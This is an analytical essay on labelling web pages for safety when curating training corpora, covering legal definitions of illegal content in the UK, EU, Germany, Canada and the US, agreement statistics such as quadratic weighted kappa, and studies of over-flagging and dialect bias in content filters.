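People use "illegal" for three different relations between a text and a crime:

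| Relation | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing or publishing the text is a crime | Manual on abusing children | Illegal unless the holder has a defence |
| The text helps or urges someone to commit a crime | Guide to card fraud | Depends on the country and often on the writer's intention |
| The text describes a crime | Newspaper report of a murder trial | Lawful |

The propella-1 definition covers material that breaks the law and text that promotes crime. It doesn't mention text that only describes crime, so an annotator who looked mainly at the subject could give a report of a terrorism trial the "illegal" label.

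Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), the UK communications regulator's guide for platforms and search engines, treats content as illegal only if using, possessing, viewing or publishing it amounts to an offence. It explicitly rules out treating content, such as a video of an assault, as illegal merely because it describes or shows a crime.

Text that helps with a crime is harder to label. Encouraging or assisting an offence is often an offence in itself, but content can also make a crime easier without being illegal. Ofcom's example is an adult who talks to a child online and may be preparing an offence but hasn't yet committed one. Whether text helps with a crime also depends on where the reader lives. A guide to growing cannabis at home helps people break the law in Britain, but not in most of Canada.

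Ofcom's category of "illegal content" excludes intellectual property offences. The pirated children's cookbook therefore isn't illegal content under the British rules, although it fits the wording of propella-1's top level.

### Terrorist text

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which is still in force, deals with removal rather than punishment. An authority in a member state can order a hosting service to take down terrorist content within an hour. The definition covers material that does any of the following:

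- incites terrorist offences, including by glorifying them
- asks people to commit such offences or join in a terrorist group's activities
- threatens to commit them
- teaches the use of weapons or other methods for the purpose of terrorism

Material is exempt if someone disseminates it for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. The exemption also covers polemical views in public debate. An assessment has to establish the "true purpose" of the dissemination, so claiming a good purpose isn't enough.

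British criminal law is stricter about instructions. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, possess or view information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence, but Ofcom considers one unlikely if the information is on a public website. Research may be a reasonable excuse for a manual in a closed group, provided that only people who want it for research can access it.

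If a hobbyist posts a bomb-making manual out of curiosity, an EU reviewer has to ask whether it gives instruction for the purpose of terrorism, while a reviewer following Ofcom can judge the manual by its content alone. Ofcom is more flexible about propaganda. A killer's manifesto is normally illegal to publish, but not if the context shows that it is part of a research publication or an anti-terrorism website.

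The EU exemption depends on why someone disseminates a text, so the text's status can change when it is copied elsewhere. A propaganda leaflet might be terrorist content on the forum where a crawler found it, but not in a corpus that a university publishes for research. A court might reject that argument for a corpus of billions of unread pages, though the exemption's wording could support it. The EU rules also apply only to services that store material for users and make it public, so they would not cover a corpus on a company's own servers, however its texts were labeled.

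Officials, too, find this definition difficult to apply. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on interviews with authorities, hosting companies, academics and civil society groups. Most of the experts interviewed, including a majority of those from the authorities, wanted a clearer definition. Glorification caused the most difficulty, and some officials said their national law had no such concept.

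Several experts also objected that the underlying definitions came from criminal law, where a court examines the evidence of intent, and were a poor fit for quick administrative decisions. The same objection applies to an annotator model, which decides far more quickly. Some officials told FRA that, because of the uncertainty, they act only on clear-cut cases, which would be sensible for annotators too.

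### Holocaust denial

Section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to publicly deny, approve of or play down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the section mainly protects public peace, and German legal scholars reject the idea that it protects historical truth. An annotator therefore can't determine whether a statement is illegal by checking whether it is false. Teaching, research and reporting are exempt, so a historian may reprint a denier's pamphlet to refute it.

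In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same pamphlet. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio, the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A pamphlet doesn't meet that test merely by being false or offensive.

In August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, put forward a bill to make denying Israel's right to exist a new offence under section 130, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). If the bill becomes law, publishing some pages already in training corpora could become a crime in Germany, even if their text stays the same.

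### Written sexual material about children

Photographs of child sexual abuse are illegal in Canada, the UK and the US, but the three countries treat text differently.

Canada has the broadest rule. Since 1993, section 163.1 of its Criminal Code has covered written material that advocates sexual offences against minors. A 2005 amendment added writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such acts for a sexual purpose. Possession is a crime, and a text is not exempt merely because it is fiction. The law allows a defence for legitimate purposes such as science, medicine, education and art, if the material poses no undue risk of harm to minors.

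The UK has an offence of possessing text, limited to items that contain advice on sexually abusing children. Ofcom tells platforms to assume that nobody has a legitimate reason to hold such an item on their services unless there is very strong evidence to the contrary. Other writing can fall under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which covers the publication of text that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. Ofcom treats an obscene text as relevant here if it encourages sexual offences against children, and there is a defence for works that serve the public good.

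The main US federal statute on child sexual abuse material applies to visual depictions. Distributing a written story can still be a crime if the story is obscene. Under the test from Miller v. California (1973), obscenity depends partly on local community standards and on whether the work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Whether a story is illegal to distribute can therefore vary within the country.

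Possessing a sexual story about a fictional child could therefore be a crime in Canada, while in the other two countries the main question would be whether publishing or distributing it was obscene. A survivor's memoir should be lawful in all three, since it neither encourages abuse nor describes it for a sexual purpose.

### Any country or every country?

The propella-1 definition refers to "major jurisdictions" without listing them or saying whether a text must break the law in one of them or in all of them. If one is enough, Holocaust denial is illegal because Germany bans it. A page that mocks a Chinese war hero could also be illegal, because China made serious insults to its heroes and martyrs a crime in 2021. Few curators in Europe or America would want to remove that page. If the text must break the law in all of them, American free speech law decides most of the difficult cases, and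 Holocaust denial no longer counts as illegal.

What counts as illegal may differ even within one country. Ofcom has to cover three legal systems within the UK. Where an offence depends on recklessness, the test in English law is usually whether this particular person recognised a risk, while the test in Scots law is usually what a reasonable person would have realised.

### How a regulator judges illegality

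Ofcom's method applies section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023. A reviewer considers the person who posted or shared the content, not anyone shown in it, and asks three questions:

1. Are there reasonable grounds to infer that the person did what the offence describes?
2. Are there reasonable grounds to infer the required state of mind, such as intent, recklessness, dishonesty or knowledge?
3. Are there reasonable grounds to infer that a defence applies?

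The content is illegal if the answers are yes, yes and no. "Reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower standard than the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard used in criminal courts. If a bot posted the content, the reviewer considers the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. A repost counts as new content, so the reviewer considers the state of mind of the person who reposted it.

A page might praise a banned terrorist group and ask readers to support it. The reviewer checks the group's name against the government's list to establish the conduct part of the offence. Ofcom lets the reviewer infer the poster's state of mind from the act of posting, unless the page looks like a joke, fiction or news. The same words would not be illegal if an anti-terrorism institute had posted them as an exhibit.

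Judging whether content is illegal takes more legal knowledge than a one-line definition can supply. Ofcom expects reviewers to understand UK law sufficiently, and its guidance includes a long legal annex. For one group of financial offences, it advises platforms to adopt the Financial Conduct Authority's opinion because it considers the law too complicated for a content moderator.

### Which of these facts does the text contain?

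Without the user profiles, earlier posts and complaints that a platform can check, a corpus annotator would have to find the relevant facts in the text alone:

| Fact | Why it matters | Available from extracted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable instructions for an attack | Nearly settles the offence of possessing information useful to terrorists | Yes |
| Support for a banned group | Can be an offence if the group is on the official list | Yes, if the annotator has the list |
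| Who posted it | A research body may have a lawful purpose | Only if the text names the publisher |
| Whether the public could read it | Makes a reasonable excuse unlikely | No, but a page in a public web crawl was public |
| Events at the time | Can turn an ordinary map into a list of targets | Sometimes |
| Effect on a victim | Helps to establish harassment | Rarely |
| Where a link leads | Linking to child abuse material is itself illegal | Often not, because extraction may drop the address |

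Under the last row, a plain list of links could be among the most serious documents in a crawl. An annotator can't safely check such a list, because that would mean opening the links.

Harassment is hard to identify from a single document because the offence requires a course of conduct with at least two incidents, and one page seldom contains both. Ofcom gives no examples for several offences of abuse, harassment and racial hatred because so much depends on context. An EU official told FRA that they leave alone educational platforms they know, a judgement that also depends on who published the material.

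A text alone can be almost enough to decide whether some offences have been committed, mainly those that concern instructions, but other offences depend on facts the text doesn't contain. If a model has to label text for all of them, some labels will rest on guesses about those facts, and readers won't be able to tell from the label which facts were guessed.

### Handling material that may be illegal

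Somebody has to read illegal text to check whether a model labels it correctly, and reading it may be a crime. In the UK, it can be a crime to view a terrorist manual or possess a guide to abusing children. A research team may have a good defence, but it would want a lawyer's advice before an annotator opened the files. Real examples are therefore likely to be scarce in both training and test sets.

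Content filters on commercial model interfaces are another obstacle. They blocked some documents that Idahl and colleagues then had to label by hand. These filters probably block mostly documents that belong in the upper levels, so the labels for those levels would come disproportionately from a few people or from services with looser filters. A provider that changed its filter could also shift the line between harmful and illegal, even if nobody edited the rubric.

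A refusal should not automatically count as an "illegal" label, because a filter may refuse a document for its subject. It could refuse the clinic's suicide-prevention guide along with a terrorist manual. Running an openly available model on the curator's own computers avoids the provider's filter, but the law on possession still applies.

Published labels could also help someone find illegal text. Each propella-1 record includes a one-sentence description, so a person could filter by label, search the descriptions and retrieve the document from the original corpus. Idahl and colleagues leave the text out of the records, which is a good safeguard if the material has already disappeared from public corpora, but a much weaker one if anyone can still download it.

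Publishing the safety labels might itself cause legal trouble, because Ofcom treats directions to terrorist manuals or child abuse material as illegal in their own right. A court may well distinguish a table of labels from such directions, since the table is meant to help people remove the material. A publisher could still reduce the risk by leaving the records labelled illegal out of the public table and sending them privately to whoever hosts the corpus.

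The rubric's instruction for this level, "immediate rejection", may also be the wrong response. British platforms must report child sexual abuse content that they detect to the National Crime Agency. The EU regulation requires hosting services to preserve the terrorist content they remove if it is needed for an appeal or a criminal investigation. These duties apply to online services, and a corpus curator may have different ones or none. But if a pipeline deletes the document without recording its source, the curator can't report it.

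### Reject it, or flag it for a lawyer?

The argument for keeping "illegal" as a rejection level is mainly practical. A curator doesn't need to prove an offence to leave a page out of a corpus, and the page stays on the web. Illegal text is rare, so a cautious rule should remove little useful text, provided the annotator doesn't flag many lawful pages. Legal review is also slow. If a model flagged only one in 10,000 of the three billion documents annotated with propella-1, lawyers would have to read 300,000.

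Platforms have a similar shortcut. Ofcom accepts that a platform needn't judge illegality if its own terms already ban everything the law does. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act and Ofcom's guidance give platforms an incentive to write rules broader than the criminal law, to avoid difficult questions about intent and defences. Users then lose lawful posts. If a corpus is filtered in the same way, a model learns less from lawful text about grim subjects.

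But this supports a broad rejection rule, not labelling everything the rule catches illegal. That label suggests a legal finding, which a model usually can't make from the text alone. The label can also go out of date as guidance and law change. The first version of the British guidance dates from December 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ofcom Online Safety Guidance on Judgement for Illegal Content*). Ofcom published a correction in July 2025 (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2025) and reached version 3.0 in June 2026. The government can also add a group to its list of banned organisations at any time, while old web crawls still contain pages that supporters wrote when the group was lawful.

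Splitting the level would work better. Curators could automatically exclude a few kinds of text defined by content, such as instructions for terrorist attacks, guides to abusing children and sexual writing about minors. Annotators can recognise these from the words alone, and curators have good reason to leave them out even where they are lawful. The category should have a plain name, such as "excluded material", and the pipeline should keep enough information for curators to report the material if the law requires it.

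Everything else would get its ordinary level for harm or explicitness, plus an optional flag for possible illegality that gives the country, the offence and the date of the check. Lawyers would need to review only the flags for countries where the developer works or plans to publish the corpus. A Holocaust-denial pamphlet might be labelled "harmful", with the flag "Germany, section 130(3), December 2026". A developer in Munich could take legal advice before redistributing the pamphlet, while one in California could decide on the harm label alone.

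## How consistently do people and models assign the levels?

Rules about context, audience and law are useful only if annotators who follow them assign the same level. Trained people can agree fairly well about web pages, as Mendu and colleagues' two specialists did. Idahl and colleagues tested propella-1's labels on the five-level scale against another model's instead of people's, so we don't know what share of its safety labels are right.

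### Measuring agreement on ordered levels

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of documents to which two annotators assign the same level. It is misleading when most documents have the same level. If 80 of 100 documents are safe, an annotator who labels every document safe without reading any of them still agrees with the reference labels 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each level. It subtracts that chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can also handle more than two annotators and missing labels. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, so if one annotator labels a document illegal, a second annotator's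 label of "safe" counts the same as a label of "harmful".

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the two labels. With k levels numbered in order, the penalty for labels i and j is:

w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

QWK compares the total penalty with the total that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − [Σ w(i, j) × O(i, j)] / [Σ w(i, j) × E(i, j)]

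O(i, j) is the number of documents that one annotator put at level i and the other at level j. E(i, j) is the number expected if both annotators had assigned levels at random, each using every level as often as they actually did.

The invented example below has 100 documents. Each row is a reference level, and the columns show where an annotator put those documents.

| Reference label | Safe | Mild concerns | NSFW | Harmful | Illegal |
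|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (80) | 76 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild concerns (10) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NSFW (5) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful (4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Illegal (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ten documents are one level off. On a five-level scale, each adds a penalty of 1/16, so the observed penalty is 0.625. The expected penalty is the total that chance would produce across all 25 combinations of reference and annotator labels. For example, chance would produce 80 × 1 / 100 = 0.8 documents labeled safe in the reference and illegal by the annotator, each with the maximum penalty of 1. The expected penalty comes to 8.63, so QWK is 1 − 0.625 / 8.63, or 0.93.

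### What QWK misses on this scale

The formula treats all steps as equally large, so confusing NSFW with harmful receives one sixteenth of the maximum penalty, the same as confusing safe with mild concerns. But the criterion also changes between NSFW and harmful, and that step is a natural place for a curator to put the deletion cutoff.

Four invented annotators, tested on the same 100 documents, show how much this matters:

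| Annotator | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the ten errors above | 90% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Makes the same errors and also calls the illegal document safe | 89% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Always swaps NSFW and harmful, but is otherwise perfect | 91% | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Calls everything safe | 80% | 0 | 0 |

QWK suitably penalizes the annotator who misses the illegal document, lowering the score by 0.14 for one serious error, and it gives a score of zero to the annotator who labels everything safe. But it gives its highest score to the annotator who mislabels every NSFW and every harmful document. If a curator used that annotator's labels to delete everything rated harmful or above, they would lose five NSFW pages, perhaps including the surgical account, and keep all four harmful ones.

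A curator who has chosen a cutoff should therefore ask for precision and recall at that cutoff. The full table of reference labels against annotator labels is better, because precision and recall at any other cutoff can be calculated from it. Weighted kappa can also use other penalties, so a team could penalize disagreements across the line between NSFW and harmful more heavily, provided it fixed the penalties before seeing the results.

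QWK also depends on the mix of documents in the test. If the first annotator had the same error rates on a set of 1,000 documents, 980 of them safe, the score would drop from 0.93 to 0.73, because small errors on safe pages would make up most of the disagreement and there would be few serious documents to get right. A QWK from a test set rich in harmful text is therefore a poor guide to agreement on an ordinary crawl.

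### How propella-1 scored

Idahl and colleagues tested their propella-1 models on 3,000 documents, using labels from Google's large commercial model Gemini-3-Pro as the reference. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 overall, the 1.7-billion model 0.737 and the 0.6-billion model 0.729. The largest beat Gemini-3-Flash, a lighter model from the same family as the reference, and all the openly available general-purpose models in the comparison. Those models had the full rubric in their prompts, and the ones also tested with propella-1's short prompt scored lower with it.

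The overall score of 0.779 is an average over 17 properties, so it is not a measure of safety labelling. It uses QWK for the 11 ordered properties, F1 for the yes-or-no field on personal data, and intersection-over-union (the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either of them chose) for the five fields that can take several labels. Because it averages three different statistics, the score has no plain meaning, and 0.779 does not mean that 78% of labels are right.

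Content safety is one of the 11 ordered properties, so it makes up one seventeenth of the overall score. If its QWK fell from 0.8 to zero, the overall score would drop by only 0.047, slightly less than the gap between the largest and smallest propella-1 models. Idahl and colleagues chart the scores for individual properties, including content safety, but don't give a separate number for safety in their text. A curator who wants to rely on the safety field needs that number, and preferably the counts behind it.

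The test also has few documents of the kind that are hardest to label for safety. If the 3,000 documents had the same mix of languages as the training set, about 27 would be in Finnish. If 4% of those were above safe, as in German web text, the test would include only about one Finnish document above safe. The real mix may be more favourable, but Idahl and colleagues warn that their samples for each language may be too small to detect differences in reliability.

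### Why agreement with a model is not accuracy

On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, Idahl and colleagues call Gemini-3-Pro's labels "groundtruth" and assume that they are as good as annotation can get. In the paper, they more cautiously describe the labels as a proxy and acknowledge that propella-1 and Gemini-3-Pro may share biases, because propella-1 learned from the output of similar large models. Even when their agreement is high, both models could be making the same errors, which human annotators would notice.

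Suppose Gemini-3-Pro labels the clinic's suicide-prevention guide "harmful" because the guide mentions self-harm. A small model that copies the mistake gets full credit, and one that correctly answers "mild concerns" loses marks. Because the test uses Gemini-3-Pro's labels as the reference, no model can score higher than Gemini-3-Pro, even if it judges the page more accurately.

Choosing a reference model also means choosing a degree of strictness. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 language models use written rubrics to grade the severity of 2,904 records of coding agents' work from 1 to 10. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to grade severely, while Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus were more conservative. These tendencies may not carry over, because coding records are very different from web pages and Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than the model Idahl and colleagues used. But if models differ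 as much in judging web pages, the same propella-1 labels would score differently against a different reference model.

The comparison is still useful because it shows that a small model can reproduce most of the labels a much larger model assigns with the rubric, at a cost low enough to make billions of labels possible. Only people can check whether the larger model applies the rubric correctly, and checking a few hundred pages, mainly from the upper levels, would be a good start.

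### Scorers that rated harmless text as unsafe

Maini and colleagues compared some model scores with human ones when choosing a scorer for their 0-to-5 rubric. They tried five small language models on 128 web pages. About a quarter of the answers from Meta's Llama models were not in the required format, so the team began each answer for the model, which also prevented it from reasoning before scoring.

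The Llama models then frequently gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had scored 0. One article described sunglasses a student had built, with a motor that lowered the shade in bright light. It opened with a joke about the end of the world and called the sun a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". Llama 3.1-8B scored it 4 for suggesting self-harm and possible exposure to radiation, while GPT-4o called it safe.

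Other small models made similar mistakes. One gave a 3 to a regional rainfall forecast, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", and another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for young children, citing "illegal activity". Unlike the sunglasses article, the worksheets contain no alarming words, so the model seems to have picked a reason from the rubric that had nothing to do with the text. A written reason helps reviewers spot such errors, but it is poor evidence that the model had a reason for its score.

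Maini and colleagues used the higher of two scores as each page's final score. One came from Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, and the other from a much smaller classifier built on the embedding model gte-base. The table compares this combination with other options. F1 is averaged over the six levels, and the last two columns show the share of pages at or above a given score that each method also scored at or above it.

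| Method | F1 | Recall at 1 or above | Recall at 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Llama Guard | – | 0.104 | 0.265 |
| gte-base classifier | 0.411 | 0.775 | 0.682 |
| gte-large classifier | 0.453 | 0.885 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.328 | 0.901 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.349 | 0.894 | 0.523 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B and gte-base, higher score | 0.362 | 0.954 | 0.748 |

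The combination missed about 5% of the pages that scored 1 or more, but a quarter of those that scored 3 or more. Its F1 was lower than that of the gte-base classifier alone, so the extra recall came with worse overall accuracy in assigning levels. The over-sensitive Llama 3.1-8B had the best recall at 3 or above, but recall means little by itself, since a scorer that gave every page a 5 would reach 1.0 at both thresholds. The comparison doesn't list precision, though Maini and colleagues report that the combination rated too many harmless pages as unsafe.

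The figures for the profanity checker and Llama Guard are very low partly because these tools define what to flag differently from the rubric. Llama Guard is designed to detect dangerous conversations, so it isn't meant to flag a page like the wine list, which scores 1 on the 0-to-5 rubric.

Almost all of the recall figures fit a test set with 453 pages at level 1 or above, including 151 at level 3 or above. If those counts are right, Llama 3.1-8B found 118 of the 151 pages, five more than the combination.

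The two combined scorers tended to miss the same pages. The gte-base classifier found 103 of the 151 pages, Qwen found 79, and together they found 113, so Qwen added only ten. If they had missed pages independently, the pair would have found about 128. This overlap is a reason not to count agreement between two models as two independent judgments.

All these scores again measure agreement with a model, GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reference labels. The classifiers were trained on labels of the same kind, which gives them an advantage over Llama Guard and the profanity checker.

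### Why most flags can be wrong

Accepting more false positives to raise recall can make a large share of a classifier's flags wrong, even when its false-positive rate is low, because most pages are clean. For example, if 3% of pages are toxic, and a classifier catches 81% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, then in 10,000 pages it makes 243 correct flags and 194 false ones, so only about 56% of its flags are correct.

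The share of correct flags falls quickly as toxic pages become rarer. The table keeps the same recall and the same false-positive rate, and is equally illustrative:

| Share of pages that are toxic | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

The 0.3% row matches the share of FineWeb pages that Mendu and colleagues classed as toxic for hate and violence. The last row is closer to what a curator might face at the illegal level. In practice a classifier should give its top level to far fewer than 2% of clean pages, but if one page in 10,000 is toxic, that rate would have to drop to about 0.008% for half the flags to be correct. Minder and colleagues found very low precision at their classifier's top level, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

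Precision is easy to check directly. Reading 200 randomly chosen pages from those flagged at a given level will usually give an estimate within about seven percentage points of the true precision. Measuring recall takes much more reading, because the missed pages are scattered among the clean ones. In the example with 3% toxic pages, a reader would have to check about 170 unflagged pages to find one that the classifier missed. This may be why teams often measure recall on collections enriched with harmful text.

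### Long documents

Long documents raise the false-positive rate further if a classifier reads them in pieces. The gte-base classifier accepts 512 tokens at a time, so Maini and colleagues split each page into chunks and kept the highest chunk score, in line with their rubric, which also takes the highest score.

Suppose a clean document has 50 chunks, which at this chunk length is roughly 19,000 words, and each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance that no chunk is flagged is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the classifier would flag about 39% of clean documents of this length. It would flag just under 10% of clean documents with ten chunks and 87% of clean books with 200 chunks.

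Real errors cluster within documents. A classifier that misreads one chunk of a toxicology textbook will probably misread many others, while a gardening manual may produce no false flags. With the same average error rate per chunk, this clustering concentrates the false flags in fewer documents, so the share of documents with a false flag falls below 39%. Those documents are mostly about grim subjects, such as medical textbooks and histories of war.

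Splitting a text into chunks also separates each chunk from its context. If a book reprints and refutes a racist leaflet, a chunk containing only the leaflet can determine the label for the whole book.

The obvious ways to reduce false flags would also let more harmful text through. To wrongly flag only 1% of clean 50-chunk documents, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of clean chunks, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would miss more harmful text. Requiring two flagged chunks would reduce the false flags from 39% to about 9%, but would also pass a long document with a single page of bomb-making instructions. It would be better to use the maximum as a first screen and let a model that can read the whole document decide. Propella-1 could do this for most documents, since it accepts up to 64,000 tokens. However, Idahl and colleagues recommend cutting documents off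 at 50,000 characters, which would remove more than half of a 19,000-word text.

### How much people disagree

People also disagree about the labels, partly in systematic ways, so human labels are an imperfect reference for all these tests. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of opinions on each item. They recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced across age and ethnic groups, and dropped 19 for careless work, such as giving every item the same label. The other 104 all judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

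Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. A trust and safety expert had also labelled every conversation, and five other experts had checked each label.

The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Random errors would tend to produce a more even split, so the experts evidently applied a stricter standard. The majority vote also exaggerates the crowd's leniency, because a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe still counts as safe.

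Whether one group of raters agrees more than another can depend on the statistic. In the same data, Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, but white raters agreed most on two simpler measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. This can happen when a group answers "safe" nearly every time, like the annotator in the earlier example, which produces high raw agreement but little agreement beyond chance.

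These were provocative conversations with a chatbot, and a sample of ordinary web pages would contain far more easy cases. The disagreement is still relevant to the hard pages, where a curator most needs a reference label.

### Disagreement about severity

A scale with several levels adds another source of disagreement, since two people can agree that one text is worse than another and still use the numbers differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied this in two sets of ratings from 0 to 4, one of AI-generated images and the other of 107,620 online comments. They asked two things about each demographic group:

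- **Separation:** does the group generally give higher scores to items that the reference calls unsafe than to items it calls safe?
- **Ordering:** does each step up in the group's scores make it more likely that the reference calls the item unsafe?

The study first compared the image ratings with safe or unsafe labels from trained raters who had detailed guidelines. Latinx and East Asian groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else, but had the lowest scores for how well their ratings ordered the images. Among East Asian raters, images did not consistently become more likely to be unsafe under the guidelines as ratings rose from 1 to 3.

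The results changed when Mishra and colleagues used the combined judgement of all the other groups as the reference, in place of the trained raters. Black raters then scored lowest on both measures, although their scores against the guidelines had not stood out. Carelessness should have lowered their scores against both references. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective view doesn't capture harm as historically marginalised groups see it, whereas the guidelines were comprehensive enough to include it.

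Among raters of the online comments, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. According to an earlier analysis of the comments, this may be because they came from websites that young people use most, so young raters were more likely to recognise the slang and the styles of attack. Knowing the community can make a rater more accurate, and an annotator model trained on little text from a dialect or subculture is at the same disadvantage as an older rater.

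Common statistics would have missed much of this. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, correlated closely with the separation scores but hardly at all with the ordering scores. Good separation may be enough for a curator who uses a single cutoff, but one who treats the levels differently, for example by keeping level 1, tagging level 2 and rewriting level 3, also needs the ordering to be right.

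### Is disagreement error or information?

Two annotators may choose different levels because one of them made a mistake, because the rubric is unclear, or because they hold different views about what is offensive. Taking the majority of several labels is a good way to remove mistakes. An unclear rubric needs rewriting, since adding annotators won't settle what it means. If the annotators hold different views, the majority label discards information about their disagreement.

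Aroyo and colleagues concede that distinguishing sincere belief from noise needs more work. One check is to show people the same page again a month later. If their answers change, the disagreement is at least partly noise. If they give the same answers and those answers differ between groups, the disagreement probably isn't noise. *GRASP* (2023) offers a framework for testing whether disagreement follows group lines. Written reasons also help. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues examined annotators' reasons for their judgements of AI-generated images and found personal, social and cultural perceptions of harm that developers' ready-made categories don't cover.

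The weight given to disagreement should also depend on the annotators' task. Mishra and colleagues distinguish crowd raters, who express their own view, from trained raters, who apply somebody else's rules. Labelling a corpus with a rubric is the second kind of task. The annotators' backgrounds shouldn't matter there, so if two trained annotators disagree about whether a page gives usable instructions for a poison, at least one of them is wrong, or the rubric hasn't defined "usable".

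The lower levels are different because they depend on the audience, and readers react differently. Hate speech falls in between because the rubric can define it, but members of the group under attack may recognise an allusion that others miss. Averaging their labels with everyone else's would hide knowledge that a curator needs, and dropping their labels for disagreeing with the majority would be worse. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

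A curator can preserve disagreements between annotators in a human-labelled test set with little extra work, by storing each annotator's level and a short reason along with the final label. Suppose three of five annotators label the news report that quotes a slur "mild concerns" and two label it "harmful". If the two overlooked the quotation marks, they made a mistake and the majority is right. If they saw that the reporter was quoting but think a newspaper shouldn't print the word in full, more training won't change their minds. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether a quoted slur can count as harmful and add that decision to the rubric.

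## What do the labels wrongly remove, and what do they miss?

Labelling errors cluster in certain kinds of text. Filters delete more text about some people than about others, and they miss whole kinds of harm that nobody built them to detect. A curator with billions of documents would barely notice these errors if they were spread evenly across the corpus.

### The C4 word list

The first detailed evidence concerns C4's word list, which was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

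Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with deletion than words for race or ethnicity. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the deletions in that sample were therefore correct, given what the filter was meant to remove, but the mistakes also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives from the corpus.

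The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A classifier built from tweets and US census data assigned each document to a dialect.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans use, in 12 training corpora, with newer filters than earlier work on dialect. By their counts, C4's word list removed about 37% of the documents in this variety, compared with 8% of all documents.

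The researchers then tested 16 model-based filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language than those in White Mainstream English. Two of the other three were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

The weak point of the filter test is its dialect classifier, which the C4 study also used. Three native speakers trained in linguistics checked C4 texts that the classifier had picked out and found features of African American Language in 45% of those it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. The filter test used only documents with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the documents that the filters marked down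 were probably junk and should have been marked down. The 42% figure for C4 has the same problem.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues used transcripts of real conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets, so genre matters as well as dialect. This test had no comparison texts in White Mainstream English, so it can't show how much the dialect alone lowers a text's chance of being kept. The main result is in the same direction as earlier findings on toxicity classifiers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

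### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured removal by the people a document mentions instead of by its dialect. They took five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents, and linked the names in them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and birthplace. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. "Post-colonial" in the table also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

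| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
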